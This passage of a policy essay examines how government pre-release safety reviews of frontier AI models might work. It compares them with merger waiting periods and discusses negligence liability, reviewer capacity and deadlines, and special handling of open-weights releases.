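An AI developer is also freer to wait than many merger buyers were, because it usually chooses its own launch date. Its main pressure to release comes from competitors.

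For an open-weights release, the letter would do little unless it came with legal consequences. In the hypothetical, the developer would itself lose so little if the model caused harm that no estimate of the danger would make it wait. A rule making the developer pay for the harm would influence it far more than a warning.

### An open review as evidence in a lawsuit

Suppose a water utility suffers an attack on day 40 and sues the developer. It could matter in the lawsuit that the developer knew a review was open, even though that is different from knowing the model was dangerous.

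In an ordinary American negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care to prevent harm it could foresee. The utility could argue that the developer knew about unanswered safety questions and could easily have waited. The discovery on day 45 would strengthen this argument by suggesting that waiting two more weeks would have prevented the attack. The developer could answer that nobody knew on day 30 when the testers would finish or whether they would find anything, and that the attacker caused the harm.

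The strength of this evidence would depend on how the model was released. If the developer left a hosted model online after day 45, the open review would hardly matter, because by then the developer would have known about the danger. A developer that releases open weights cannot undo that decision, so even for an attack in the second year, it would still be judged on what it knew on day 31.

A judge might hesitate to let jurors hear about the review. In the JELD-WEN case, the courts kept two closed Justice Department investigations from the jury because jurors might have mistaken them for a finding that the merger was lawful. A developer could argue that jurors would make the opposite mistake and treat an open review as a finding of danger. The utility could reasonably reply that it was using the review only to show what the developer knew. In the Chicago Bridge case, by contrast, the company's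 knowledge played no part in proving the violation.

Some proposals in Congress would change this analysis. Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under such a duty, liability would depend on how carefully the developer had behaved, so an open review would be directly relevant. The SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If that liability does not depend on fault, the utility would not need to prove what the developer knew. But it is uncertain whether the provision would cover this attack, because the model did exactly what the attacker intended.

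OpenAI's blueprint also includes liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption for developers. Fatima Khan considers this the provision that would give the rest of the plan consequences, but notes that OpenAI states it only as a principle and never defines "severe risk". Bullock doubts that the threat of a lawsuit can do much on its own. Discussing private auditors, he calls such liability an "uncertain prospect" that would not stop companies from hiring the least demanding auditors.

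Using an open review as evidence could also discourage developers from submitting their models while reviews are voluntary. A plaintiff could not cite an open review against a developer that never submitted its model, so the developer's lawyers might advise against taking part. A court could avoid rewarding that refusal by treating it as evidence too. A law that made the review compulsory would remove the problem.

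### The fear of an endless review and the fear of a short clock

Critics of a continuing ban worry that officials could block a model by never reaching a decision. A developer can challenge a refusal in court, but it may have nothing to challenge while it is still waiting. Officials also have a reason to delay. They may be blamed for a disaster involving a model they approved, but few people will notice the benefits lost when a model comes out six months late. FTC commissioner Noah Phillips suspected a similar motive behind the warning letters.

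This worry is more serious because, as Fatima Khan points out, researchers have no accepted way to measure two of the risks OpenAI wants the government to evaluate. These are loss of control over a model and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If a law banned release until a model had passed tests for both, a developer could wait indefinitely for someone to invent the tests. Definitions can also take years. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies have to report.

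Defenders of a continuing ban worry more about the opposite result, that a short deadline would let developers release models because the reviewing agency lacked the staff to finish in time. Khan writes that the requirement in OpenAI's plan "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

CAISI could quickly fall behind if several developers submitted models at once. Suppose it can test two models at a time, each test takes 20 days, and four developers submit models on the same day. It would finish the first two tests on day 20 and the other two on day 40. With a 30-day deadline, half the models could be released before their tests ended, even though no single test took longer than the law allowed. Developers often release competing models within weeks of each other, so this could happen without any coordination.

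More money would help. Bullock reports that the Great American AI Act, the broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, though he cautions that the government cannot build the necessary expertise in days or even months. The SAFE AI Act's plan to place evaluators inside companies could also save time, because evaluators could start testing before a model was ready for release. But they might grow too close to the people they work beside.

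A law could address both worries by setting a deadline that officials can extend within limits. The second request in merger law already works in a similar way. For AI models, the review period could start only once the developer had given testers full access, so that the developer could not use up the time by cooperating slowly. Officials could get one extension if they explained what remained to be tested, and after that they would have to persuade a judge.

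Once the extended period ended, the American merger rule would be reasonable for a hosted model, as long as the government could quickly suspend the model and the developer could get a fast hearing. For open weights, the ban on release should last until officials or a judge had decided, because the weights could not be recalled if officials found a problem on day 45. This would be harder on developers of open models, which are often smaller and less able to fund a delay, so a law would need to limit the ban to the few models capable enough to be dangerous. The White House framework of August 2026 instead exempts open models.
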